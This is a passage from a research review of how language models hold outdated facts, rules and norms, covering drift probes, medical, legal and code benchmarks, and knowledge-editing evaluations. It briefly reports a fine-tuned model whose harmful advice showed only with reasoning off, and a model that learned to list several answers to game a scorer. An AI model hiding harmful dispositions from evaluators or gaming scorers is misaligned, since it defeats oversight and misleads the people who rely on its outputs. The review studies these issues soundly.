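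The role of tenure is largely untested. The risk formula assumes that a leader who took office last week is as likely to be replaced as one in the final month of a fixed term. Suppose two countries have each changed leader every four years, but one elected its leader just before the cutoff and the other has an election two months after it. Two years after the cutoff, the formula gives both a risk of 39%, although anyone who knew the election dates would expect a change only in the second. Training text includes a great deal about elections, contracts and retirements, and a model's activations may well reflect this information.

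Some evidence suggests that the probe responds to how recently a post changed hands. Its average score is negative for posts that last changed hands long before the cutoff, and it rises as the change gets closer to the cutoff, before any drift has occurred. Little has been written about a recently appointed holder by the cutoff, so the probe may partly respond to thin coverage. Coverage over the longer term also matters. Using Dolma, a public collection of training text, as a stand-in for the models' own data, Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's holders appeared near a year or a word such as "former". The AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest. This is consistent with the probe drawing on what the model has learned about a post's history.

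The researchers' main evidence that the signal is specific to each model comes from asking two models with different cutoffs the same questions. They chose facts that changed between the two dates, and the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in 97.5 to 99.8% of cases. But more time had also passed since that model's cutoff, so a score that grew only with elapsed time would pass the same test. Some comparisons also seem to include facts from the probes' training, since the largest has 985 questions and a fifth of the dataset is only about 700.

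*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies a different kind of probe, distinguishes predicting correctness across questions from predicting which of two answers to the same question is right. A probe can succeed at the first task by recognising hard questions. For a similarly cleaner test of drift, an evaluator could pair posts of the same kind with equal turnover, tenure and coverage at the cutoff, where only one later changed hands. If the probe could no longer tell them apart, its score would measure those risk factors. If it still could, the evaluator could next look for subtler signs in the training text, such as a scandal or an announced resignation.

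### A detector that barely worked

Hossain and colleagues also trained a linear probe on activations, but theirs performed poorly. It was meant to predict parametric temporal conflict, in which a model prefers the old name when no date is given and the new name when one is. The AUROC was 0.47 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.66 for Mistral-7B.

An earlier version scored between 0.60 and 0.69, but records about the same subject could appear in both the training and test data, and the researchers tuned the probe's probabilities on the same data they used to score it. Correcting these problems lowered every result. The corrected test has few conflicts, from 32 for the smallest Qwen model to 87 for Llama, so the AUROC of 0.47 is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.10. At the main threshold, the Mistral probe found 16 of 71 conflicts and raised 130 false alarms.

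The two studies differ in more than their results:

| | Drift probe | Conflict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | A change after the cutoff | A preference for the old name when both are in the weights |
| Negative cases | Facts with no change since the cutoff | Changes of office holder without a conflict |
| Models | Six assistants, 2 to 9 billion parameters | Four base models, 1.5 to 8 billion |
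| Activations | First meaningful token of the answer | End of the undated question |
| Layer | Chosen for the probe's accuracy | Chosen for the effect of activation patching |
| Split | By fact | By subject |
| AUROC | 0.80–0.93 | 0.47–0.66 |

The splits are equally strict in practice because almost every subject in the drift dataset has only one fact. The targets and negative cases matter more. Every record in Hossain and colleagues' data is a change of office holder, so recognising changeable posts helps a probe little there, but it can help the drift probe. Their labels are also noisy because some of the conflicts are probably due to chance, which no probe can predict.

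The results are compatible. They suggest that activations contain useful information about which facts are likely to have changed, and that nobody has yet found an equally good signal for when a model gives an old answer despite having learned a newer one. The choice of token and layer could explain part of the difference in results. Training a conflict detector on activations from the model's answer, with the layer chosen for accuracy, would show how much.

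### Choosing which answers to check

A forecast is enough to decide when to look something up. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that can check only 20% of its answers. It ranks the test questions by a score, replaces the top fifth of the answers with the correct ones from Wikidata, and leaves the rest alone. The table shows the share of stale facts each score caught, averaged over the models:

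| Score used to choose | Stale facts caught |
|---|---|
| Drift probe | 63% |
| Volatility formula | 49% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Random choice | 20% |

Entropy did more than twice as well as random choice here, so confidence is somewhat useful for finding outdated answers. For facts with no earlier change on record, the probe's lead over entropy shrank to 48% against 44%. The volatility formula is a strong practical alternative because it works with any model, including closed ones. But it needs a dated record of past changes, and a system that keeps such records up to date could look up the current answer there instead.

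The researchers also report that checking a fifth of the answers raised overall accuracy to 76.5% when the drift probe was used to choose which ones to check, compared with 73.0% for entropy and 71.7% for random selection. These figures are hard to reconcile with the study's category counts. The random result implies that the models were right about 65% of the time without any checks, but the counts allow at most about 45% on questions about later years. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the accuracy levels. In addition, every lookup in the simulation returned the right answer, which a real search tool won't always do.

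All six models have at most 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, and nobody has shown that the probe works on current frontier models. Those models contain far more information about the posts, which could make drift easier to predict or could leave mainly surprising changes to detect. Usually only the developer can run a probe on a closed model. Even the developer has to wait for enough training labels to accumulate, because they come from changes after the model's cutoff.

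## Outdated medical, legal and technical rules, and changing social norms

In most of the tests so far, a model has to state a fact, such as who holds a post. A model also has to apply rules when it suggests a treatment, advises a tenant or writes a program, and those rules also change. It may state the current rule correctly and still follow the old one, as with the letter that still begins "Dear Pope Francis".

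Asking a model about a rule can't reveal whether it would apply an outdated version during a task, because the question draws its attention to the rule. Since January 2025, for example, German tenants have been able to use email to object to the termination of their lease, where the law used to require a signed letter. A model might answer correctly when asked which form the objection must take. The evaluator learns more by asking it to help a tenant who has sent an email, and checking whether it wrongly warns them that the email doesn't count. The old and current rules must lead to different advice in the task, or the result won't show which one the model applied.

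Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, compared how well models recognise medical guidance with how well they follow it. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and generated a conversation that applied each one. Eight models recognised 71 to 90% of the recommendations when reading these conversations, but followed only 22 to 63% when writing the replies themselves. Part of the gap arises because recognising advice is easier than producing it. The recommendations weren't limited to ones that had changed, so these figures don't measure staleness, but they suggest how much a recognition test can overstate what a model does in practice.

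### Medical verdicts that changed

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a question set from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. Cochrane is an organisation that pools the research on a medical question and often updates its conclusions. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objectives into a question and its conclusions into a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. The full dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions.

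Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 research questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. Those 512 questions make up the second dataset, MedChangeQA. Two annotators checked and corrected its verdicts by hand. For instance, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children, but the 2019 update concluded that they may.

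Eight models, answering from memory, gave the earlier verdict on 32.0% (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the questions whose verdict had changed. The other six were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral 24B, Qwen 2.5 and two biomedical models, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral.

These rates are hard to interpret, because a model that picked a verdict at random would give the earlier one a third of the time. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match it 46% of the time, since that was the most common earlier verdict. Some of the apparent staleness may therefore be caution. But Vladika and colleagues also read many of the models' explanations and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. The 1,023 questions whose verdict didn't change in a later review would make good controls, but the study doesn't report results for them separately.

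*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the problem of mistaking guesses for outdated beliefs. Its 721 questions on clinical guidelines include both the current and the outdated answer, as evolveQA's cloud-service and outbreak questions do. Each also has two wrong answers that match neither version, and an "I don't know" option. GPT-5 chose the current answer 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% of the time and the two other wrong answers a combined 3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 55%, 25% and 14%. If the models had been guessing, they would have chosen the outdated answer no more often than either of the other wrong ones. However, the outdated answer may also have been more plausible than the other two, because a language model wrote those.

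Because the questions name the year of the guideline, they don't show what a model would recommend without a date cue. When Guan and colleagues changed the year to that of the older guideline, accuracy fell to between a quarter and a half of its previous level. A model that recommends the right treatment today may therefore misjudge whether a doctor ten years ago followed the guidelines of the time.

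### Following a revised guideline

*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on treatment decisions instead of quiz questions. The researchers wrote five hepatitis B cases for which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment, asked GPT-4 how to treat each patient, and had seven physicians rate the answers. Agreement with the 2024 guideline was 51% when GPT-4 didn't have the guideline's text and 91% when it did. The researchers ran the test days after the 2024 guideline came out, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned it in training. Five cases are very few, but the design is worth copying.

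A larger study suggests that supplying the new text doesn't always solve the problem. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. A language model then judged whether each reply recognised the change, was clinically correct and included everything that the revision altered. Three of the models did as follows:

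| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 80% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 92% | 78% |

Most of the incomplete answers weren't stale, however. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's replies kept outdated content, and common faults included leaving out a condition or misstating the strength of a recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence cut outdated content to 4.3% but hardly changed the share of revisions it fully applied. Outdated content was more common when the revision changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) than when it added a new one (3.0%). Two clinicians judged 144 of 300 replies incomplete, and 61 of those were also clinically wrong.

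Guidelines sometimes drop a recommendation without replacing it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug that lost its US approval for urothelial cancer. The 2025 European guideline no longer recommends the drug but still describes its history. An evaluator should therefore count an answer as stale if it recommends the drug, but not if it only mentions it.

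When a journal retracts a paper because its data were unreliable, other studies may still support the paper's conclusion. The stale belief is that the paper is good evidence. To test for it, an evaluator can ask a question on which the paper was once a leading source and check whether the model's answer still relies on it. Unretracted papers of similar age and prominence would serve as controls.

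### Amended and repealed laws

Phan and Nguyen, who built the test on Vietnam's provinces, also describe a finding from VLegal-Bench, a Vietnamese legal benchmark, that models asked which article applies choose outdated legislation over laws from 2024 and 2025. VLegal-Bench calls this "recency blindness", a term that doesn't distinguish between models that never learned the newer laws and models that learned them but default to older answers.

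Old legal advice also remains available after the law changes. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) found that a third of the answers in a legal question-and-answer collection cite at least one law that is no longer in force. Some of those answers were correct when published, and a model that learns from them or retrieves them can repeat the old rule.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests language models on German law using invented cases. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions, and legal reviewers kept 312 whose answers depend on the version of the law. In 115 of these, the law changed after November 2024, when the training data had already ended for the two models tested on them. The rest are set before an amendment, so applying today's law gives the wrong answer. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the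 judge on duty, which became lawful only that August.

The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks for the outcome. It leaves out the older cases that involve several provisions. In the last column, a program read the date in the question and used two search methods to supply only law in force on that date.

| Model and cases | From memory | Web search | Dated law supplied |
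|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, after an amendment | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, after an amendment | 24 | 63 | 83–87 |
| GPT-5.2, before an amendment | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, before an amendment | 35 | 64 | 79–81 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, before an amendment | 37 | 40 | 44–50 |

Answering from memory, GPT-5.1 got 40% of the outcomes right after an amendment, but none of its answers received full marks for legal reasoning. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so it could have been right by luck. The test may also understate how well the models can answer from memory. The prompt included an instruction to rely only on the legal texts provided, even when there were none, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions.

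Web search was an unreliable remedy. Among cases set before an amendment, models with search scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower (out of 1) on cases from before late 2014 than on later ones. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search engines favouring current versions of the law.

Prior and colleagues summarise an earlier study of overruled court decisions, *LLMs Overruled?*. The models it tested were more accurate on modern cases than on nineteenth-century ones, and less accurate the more time had passed between a decision and the one that overruled it. These results don't show how often a model would rely on an overruled case when advising someone.

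*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured how much the version of a law matters when a model is given the right section. It gave 13 models the facts of Thai court cases, along with either the text in force at the time or the current text. In one case from 2014, a woman claimed her late sister's social security payment, and the court refused because the law didn't list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, and a model given the current text awarded her the money.

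When models read the current version of an amended section, the average score fell by 0.25 on a ten-point scale, and when the section had since been repealed, it fell by 0.79. Amendments that changed only the wording, which serve as a control, made no difference, while those that changed the rule lowered the score by 0.45 points. A score based only on section numbers did not reflect the problem, because a model can cite the right section but read the wrong version of it.

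These effects are modest, but they concern common cases. Of 156,650 Thai decisions, 51% cite law that has since changed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also checked 53 legal benchmarks and report that none grades whether models apply the right version of the law, although Prior and colleagues' test, which is on their list, does.

### Deprecated code

Software developers mark a function as deprecated when they plan to remove it and want programmers to use something else. An evaluator can check whether a model's code works without an expert judge, by installing a particular version of a library and running the code.

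Running the code may not reveal outdated calls, because a deprecated function often keeps working until it is removed. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore reports a lenient score that allows deprecated calls and a strict one that doesn't. On tasks that moved code from one library version to another, the model with the best strict score passed 80% on the lenient measure and 50% on the strict one, so in about 30% of tasks its code worked but used a deprecated interface.

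Code can also fail for reasons other than outdated knowledge, so an evaluator who counted every crash as a stale belief would greatly overstate the problem. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 real changes to Python libraries and asked 11 models, all now old, to write an example using each updated function. The prompt described the change, for instance that SciPy had removed its histogram function and programmers should use NumPy's instead. On average, 43% of the code ran when models had only this description, and 66% ran when they had full documentation. Among the answers that failed to adopt the change, 16% used the old interface and 42% were omissions.

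These prompts tell the model about the change, so they don't show what it does when it isn't told. Ashik and colleagues cite an earlier study of eight Python libraries in which 25 to 38% of the calls that models wrote were deprecated. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examines which version of a library a model picks when the user doesn't name one, and whether that version is secure and can be installed.

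The newest function isn't always the right one for the library version in use. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) sets tasks for specific library versions, and one of them needs a mathematical function that PyTorch added only in later releases. With an older release, the program has to take the function from SciPy. A coding assistant failed this task even with web search. Benchmarks also need to test library changes that really happened. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark, CodeUpdateArena, for asking models to use a "reverse" option in a NumPy sorting function. The function has no such option, so a model that refuses to use it has an accurate belief rather than a stale one.

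### Norms without a date

Social norms have no official text or start date, so a reference answer is much harder to establish. For example, acceptance of unmarried couples having children has spread gradually and still varies with age, country and religion. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) argue that models need to adapt as norms shift so that they don't reproduce outdated signals from their training data. They propose research directions but don't measure how often models reproduce such signals.

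Surveys that repeat a question with comparable samples in different years can supply answers with known dates. The simplest test is to ask the model to estimate the survey result. Suppose that 35% of adults in a country found some practice acceptable in 2005, 52% in 2015 and 68% in 2025. If the model estimates 53% when the question has no date and 67% when it says "in 2025", this suggests that the model defaults to an older answer. If it estimates 53% both times, this suggests that it is missing the update. Questions on which opinion has barely changed serve as controls.

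It is harder to tell whether a model's own stance is outdated. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures stance by asking models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. It samples five answers to each question and uses GPT-4o to classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. An evaluator could compare the share of answers in each category with surveys from different years. But a model that resembles the public of 2015 might equally resemble today's over-60s, so the evaluator also needs survey results for separate groups.

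A model's apparently dated opinion may come from fine-tuning rather than from old text. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. With the Alpaca dataset, it rose by 1 point. Testing a model before and after fine-tuning would help show where such an opinion came from.

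A norm that people dispute hasn't necessarily changed. If opinion on immigration splits evenly in both 2015 and 2025, neither side's view is outdated. Small shifts between surveys may also be noise. With 1,000 people in each survey, two results near 50% have to differ by more than about 4 points to stand out from sampling error. In the invented example above, the rise from 35% to 68% is a real change, although a third of adults still disagree. A cautious evaluator would call a stance outdated only if a clear majority of the relevant population once accepted it and a clear majority now rejects it.

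Whether a model should adopt current opinion is a question of values. People ask models how a joke or a form of address will come across, and advice based on the manners of 1995 can cause offence. Because old text accumulates, a model that never adjusts may also apply standards that most of its users have abandoned. But popularity doesn't make a view right. If public opinion turned against a minority, a model that followed the polls would too. A widely used model could also influence the opinion it is supposed to track.

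These objections apply to adopting the majority view, not to reporting it. A model can accurately report that most people now accept a practice and still give reasons against it. An evaluator can therefore mark a description of public opinion right or wrong, but must decide what answer the model should give before marking its stance.

### When a developer changes its own rules

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI announced a revision of its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version organises the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and drops much of the detailed style guidance. A model whose training reflected the earlier version could keep the habits it learned, because they would be stored in its weights, unlike an instruction that a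 user gives and then withdraws in conversation.

An evaluator could check for habits left over from an old version of the Model Spec by giving the model ordinary requests for which the old and new versions call for different replies, and others for which they agree. Asking the model to recite the Spec would only test its recall. Dropped rules are harder to test, because dropping a rule doesn't forbid what it required. If the old version favoured short answers and the new one leaves length to the model's judgment, a short answer counts as a leftover habit only when the user plainly needs a long one.

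*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a before-and-after test that would suit this purpose, although it was built to detect harm from fine-tuning. The test asks most questions in six wordings, and a language model classifies the answers. Kaplan also compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, to estimate how much of an apparent change is noise.

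Suppose a model trained on the old rules follows a retired rule in 90% of the cases where it no longer applies, and its successor does so in 30%. If two samples from the successor differ by only 3 points, sampling noise doesn't explain the 30%, but general training text still could. If a similar model that never trained on the old rules follows the retired rule in 25% of these cases, the earlier version accounts for only about 5 of the successor's 30 points.

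The evaluator should run the test both with and without reasoning. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no different from those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A habit learned from an outdated rule might likewise stay hidden until someone turns reasoning off to save money.

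## Whether an edited fact changes the facts that depend on it

When a model names the new pope but gives his predecessor's birthplace as his, outsiders can rarely tell why, because they don't know what its training text contained about either man. Researchers avoid this problem by changing one fact themselves in a model whose other knowledge they have already tested. They then ask the model about facts that depend on the changed one and about facts that should stay the same.

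### How researchers edit a fact

Most editing methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In an example from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026), the subject is Lionel Messi, the relation is "plays for", and the edit changes the object from FC Barcelona to Inter Miami.

Locate-then-edit methods rewrite the weights directly. To find which weights to edit, researchers run the model on a prompt about Messi, then run it again with random noise added to the tokens of his name, which usually stops the model from giving its original answer. They then restore the original activations at one place at a time and see where this best recovers the answer. In all four models that Park and Jo traced, one such place was the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject's name.

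The method then treats a weight matrix W in one of those layers as a kind of lookup table. The matrix turns an input vector k (the key, which represents the subject) into an output vector (the value, which carries what the model recalls about it). A search finds a new value v* that makes the model answer "Inter Miami", and the method adds a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k = v*. The smallest change that does this is:

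Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

For another subject with the key k′, the output then changes by:

Δk′ = (v* − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k)

If the last fraction is 0.1, the other subject gets a tenth of the change meant for Messi. If the two keys are perpendicular, it gets none. An edit can therefore change unrelated facts whose keys are similar to Messi's and fail to change related facts whose keys are dissimilar.

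ROME, an early method, uses a refined version of this formula in a single layer. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts Δ so that the keys for a sample of existing knowledge still produce their old outputs. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) removes from k the part that many subjects share, which should reduce the overlap with other keys.

Learned editors use a second network to compute the change to the model's weights. In MEND, this network transforms the gradient, the direction in which ordinary training on the new fact would move the weights, before it is applied. MEND trains the network on many sample edits so that the edited model will answer rewordings of the new fact correctly and keep its answers to unrelated questions. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) instead trains its network on questions about facts that depend on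 the edited one.

The simplest method is to state the new fact in the prompt, but the change lasts only while that statement stays in the context. Researchers also use ordinary fine-tuning, sometimes on large sets of generated documents that treat the fact as true (synthetic document finetuning).

### What one edit should change

Suppose an evaluator takes a model trained in 2025 and edits the British prime minister from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham. Before testing the result, the evaluator has to decide what should follow from the edit:

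| Question | Before | After | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which year was the prime minister born? | 1962 | 1970 | Must change |
| Which national office does Andy Burnham hold? | None | Prime minister | Must change |
| Which party does the prime minister belong to? | Labour | Labour | Depends on the edit, same answer |
| In which year was Keir Starmer born? | 1962 | 1962 | Must not change |
| Who was prime minister in January 2025? | Starmer | Starmer | Must not change |
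| Who is mayor of Greater Manchester? | Burnham | ? | Left open |
| Who is chancellor? | Reeves | ? | Left open |

The party question is a poor test of propagation, because a model that still names Starmer as prime minister also answers "Labour". The question about January 2025 is harder than it looks, because an edit that stores only "prime minister: Burnham" has no start date and may overwrite the answer for earlier dates as well as the current one.

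An edit that makes Burnham prime minister makes it unlikely that he is still a mayor, but it doesn't establish who succeeded him, and a new prime minister may keep the old chancellor. An evaluator therefore shouldn't mark either "Reeves" or "I don't know" as a failure to propagate. To score these questions, the evaluator would have to supply more than one fact about the event. This is easier for Vietnam's 2025 reform, because official tables record everything that changed.

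### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Early tests of editing checked whether the model repeated the new fact in other words and whether similar facts about other subjects survived. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, added the consequences of the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers facts within two links of the edited one and sorts the questions by six criteria. They illustrate these with an invented edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

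| Criterion | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
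| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

The first four criteria test whether an edit carries through to the facts that depend on it, and the last two test whether it changes facts that should stay the same. The edits include 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, which are plausible real updates, and 2,000 invented substitutions, half of them about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions.

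*MQuAKE* (2023) mainly uses questions that chain two to four facts, at least one of them edited. For instance, after an edit making Rishi Sunak prime minister, the model should give a new answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" One part of the benchmark uses invented edits and another uses real changes. Each chain has three phrasings, and the model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly. This scoring is generous, since a model with an independent 20% chance on each phrasing would score 49%.

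### Propagation accuracy

A wrong answer about the prime minister's year of birth can have three causes. The edit may have failed, the model may never have learned Burnham's year of birth, or it may contain both facts but fail to combine them. Only the last is failed propagation. To isolate it, the evaluator records three values for each dependent question, using 1 for yes and 0 for no. E is whether the edited model gives the new fact when asked directly, L is whether the model had learned the linking fact (Burnham's year of birth) before the edit, and D is whether the edited model answers the dependent question correctly.

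propagation accuracy = Σ (E × L × D) / Σ (E × L)

Suppose there are 100 edits, each with one dependent question. The edit succeeds in 80 cases, the model knows the linking fact in 50 of those, and it answers 20 of those 50 questions correctly. Its propagation accuracy is 40%. Dividing by all 100 questions would give 20%, but would count failed edits and unknown linking facts as failed propagation.

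Asking about the linking fact again after the edit also helps. If the model now gets Burnham's birth date wrong, the edit has caused collateral change, which led to the wrong answer about the prime minister.

Cohen and colleagues filter their data in this way. Among the recent facts, only 29% of the questions passed the filter for GPT-2 and 55% for GPT-3. For popular subjects, 71% passed for GPT-2 and 94% for GPT-3.

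This filter makes it hard to compare editing methods, because each is scored only on the edits it made successfully. Suppose the model knows every linking fact. If method A makes all 100 edits and gets 50 dependent answers right, while method B makes only the 40 easiest edits and gets 28 right, B scores 70% and A scores 50%. But A may have got 32 of those same 40 right, or 80%. A fair comparison uses only the edits that both methods made successfully and reports how many each failed to make. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every method the same unfiltered questions, so their scores are comparable but mix failed propagation with missing knowledge.

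### Scores in 2023 and since

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues found that weight-editing methods averaged 38 to 66% over the six criteria. After editing with ROME, GPT-J answered 54% of logical generalisation questions correctly for random facts but only 5.5% for popular subjects, which have more facts attached to them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best, beating ROME by 29 points on Meta's first LLaMA model. In the *MQuAKE* tests, edited models also recalled the new facts accurately but often failed the chained questions.

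When Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures by LLaMA after ROME edits, only 20.5% were stale, meaning that the model repeated the original answer. In 45% the model avoided answering, for example by calling the matter a mystery, and the rest were other errors. An evaluator looking for stale beliefs should therefore sort wrong answers about dependent facts into the same groups as answers about changed facts.

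Later methods try to update the dependent facts too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for rules in Wikidata, such as that the First Lady is the president's spouse, and asks a language model which rules hold generally. When someone changes who the president is, the system applies the rule, asks the model for the new president's spouse, and updates the First Lady as well.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, compared five methods on RippleEdits, including AlphaEdit. The table shows results from all three studies, as the percentage of dependent questions that the edited model answered correctly:

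| Method | Model | Questions | Correct | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Llama-3-8B | Logical generalisation | 19 | Dong and colleagues |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | Llama-3-8B | Logical generalisation | 59 | Dong and colleagues |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-1B | Answer not in the edit | 13 | Liu and colleagues |
| PropMEND | Llama-3.2-1B | Answer not in the edit | 22 | Liu and colleagues |
| New fact in the prompt | Llama-3.2-1B | Answer not in the edit | 22 | Liu and colleagues |
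| MEMIT | GPT-J | All dependent facts | 58 | Huang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | All dependent facts | 67 | Huang and colleagues |

MEMIT's propagation score is 13%, 19% or 58%, depending on the model and the choice of questions. This spread is bigger than most of the differences between methods, so a propagation score means little unless the model and questions are reported with it.

ChainEdit improves scores on RippleEdits, but the gain is narrow. The system writes each consequence into the model as a separate edit, so the result shows that its rules cover many of the test's questions. Dong and colleagues looked for rules about the same relations that RippleEdits uses. On questions that chain facts together, the score rose only from 34% to 37%. The extra edits also interfered with each other, and the share of original edits that succeeded fell from 99.8% to 90%, though a modified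 version of MEMIT mostly fixed this.

PropMEND seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of consequence. Liu and colleagues built a second test with invented people and well-known places, asking questions such as "What is the currency of the country that Adam Jacobson was born in?" The edited model answered 64.0% of questions correctly when the entities and relations came from the editor's training, but only 17.7% when both were new. The other methods did worse still.

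Park, Kim and Jo report that after a run of 1,000 edits, SUIT preserves unedited knowledge much better than AlphaEdit in three models. Their two main benchmarks test rewordings of the edited fact and facts about other subjects, so they don't show whether facts that depend on the edited one change.

### Answers that don't measure propagation

A model can answer many of the questions in RippleEdits by copying from the edit. After the Prince edit, "Nicholas Carminowe" is the right answer to the questions about the founder of Paisley Park Records and about Prince Roger Nelson, and an edited model may say the name whenever Prince comes up. Liu and colleagues found that 31.9% of the questions in their test set had answers that appear word for word in the edit. Among the questions that test propagation, the share was 46% (1,373 of 2,959).

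Fine-tuning the whole model on the new fact raised accuracy on the copyable questions from 12% to 76%, but accuracy on the others fell from 9% to 8%. Averaging over both kinds of question would have made it look as if the edit had substantially changed the dependent facts, when it had not.

RippleEdits also counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens. *EtCon* (2025) describes a model that learned during training to list several answers so that one of them would be right. A scorer that only checks for the name would accept such a list.

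A model can also reach the right answer through incorrect intermediate steps, as with the prime minister's party. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore has the model state each intermediate answer and gives credit only if every step is correct. A model that reasons "the prime minister is Keir Starmer, and Starmer belongs to Labour" would fail.

The opposite error occurs when the model's belief about a linking fact differs from the benchmark's. Suppose an edit says that someone graduated from a certain university, and the test question is which city that person studied in. If the model already believed the university was in another city, it may combine its beliefs correctly and still be marked wrong. Dong and colleagues propose dropping such questions, rewriting the reference answer to fit the model's belief, or stating the linking fact in the question. The last option tests whether the model can combine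 the facts, but not whether it would recall the linking fact unprompted.

### Invented edits and broken answers

Researchers often use invented edits because they can be sure the model hasn't already learned them. But nobody has worked out what else would be true if an invented edit were true. For example, one edit in RippleEdits changes Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who died centuries ago. The edit doesn't determine whether he now lives in the past or she lives in the present.

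Even the Prince example is unclear. Cohen and colleagues use his mother as an example of a fact that should stay the same, but their paper also describes a rule that siblings share a mother, so a new sibling could change who she is. Dong and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity for fathers. If A becomes B's sibling, A may have joined B's family, which changes A's father, or B may have joined A's, which changes B's father. An answer based on the other reading gets no credit, although it is just as logical.

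*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reproduces an example from MQuAKE that makes the American music manager Lou Pearlman a citizen of India and moves India's capital to Taloga, a small town in Oklahoma. The expected answer to "What is the capital of the country to which Lou Pearlman belonged?" is "Taloga". The edits imply this answer, but they don't determine whether Taloga is now in Asia. Using real updates largely avoids this kind of ambiguity, but requires checking that the model didn't already know the updated facts.

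MQuAKE had another problem when researchers loaded all its edits at once. An edit written for one question could change the correct answer to another, for example by changing a capital that both questions relied on. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that such conflicts made 998 of the 3,000 reference answers wrong in the most widely used subset, so a method that applied every edit perfectly would have been marked wrong on a third of the questions. These conflicts don't arise when a method applies and undoes one question's edits at a time, so scores from the two procedures aren't comparable.

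The benchmark's developers addressed the conflicts in 2024, and *EtCon* uses a later version. Zhong, Lu and colleagues audited the benchmark again in *MQuAKE-Remastered* (2025) and argue that research on these chained questions needs reliable evaluations to advance. Anyone citing a MQuAKE score should state its version.

### Damage to facts that should stay the same

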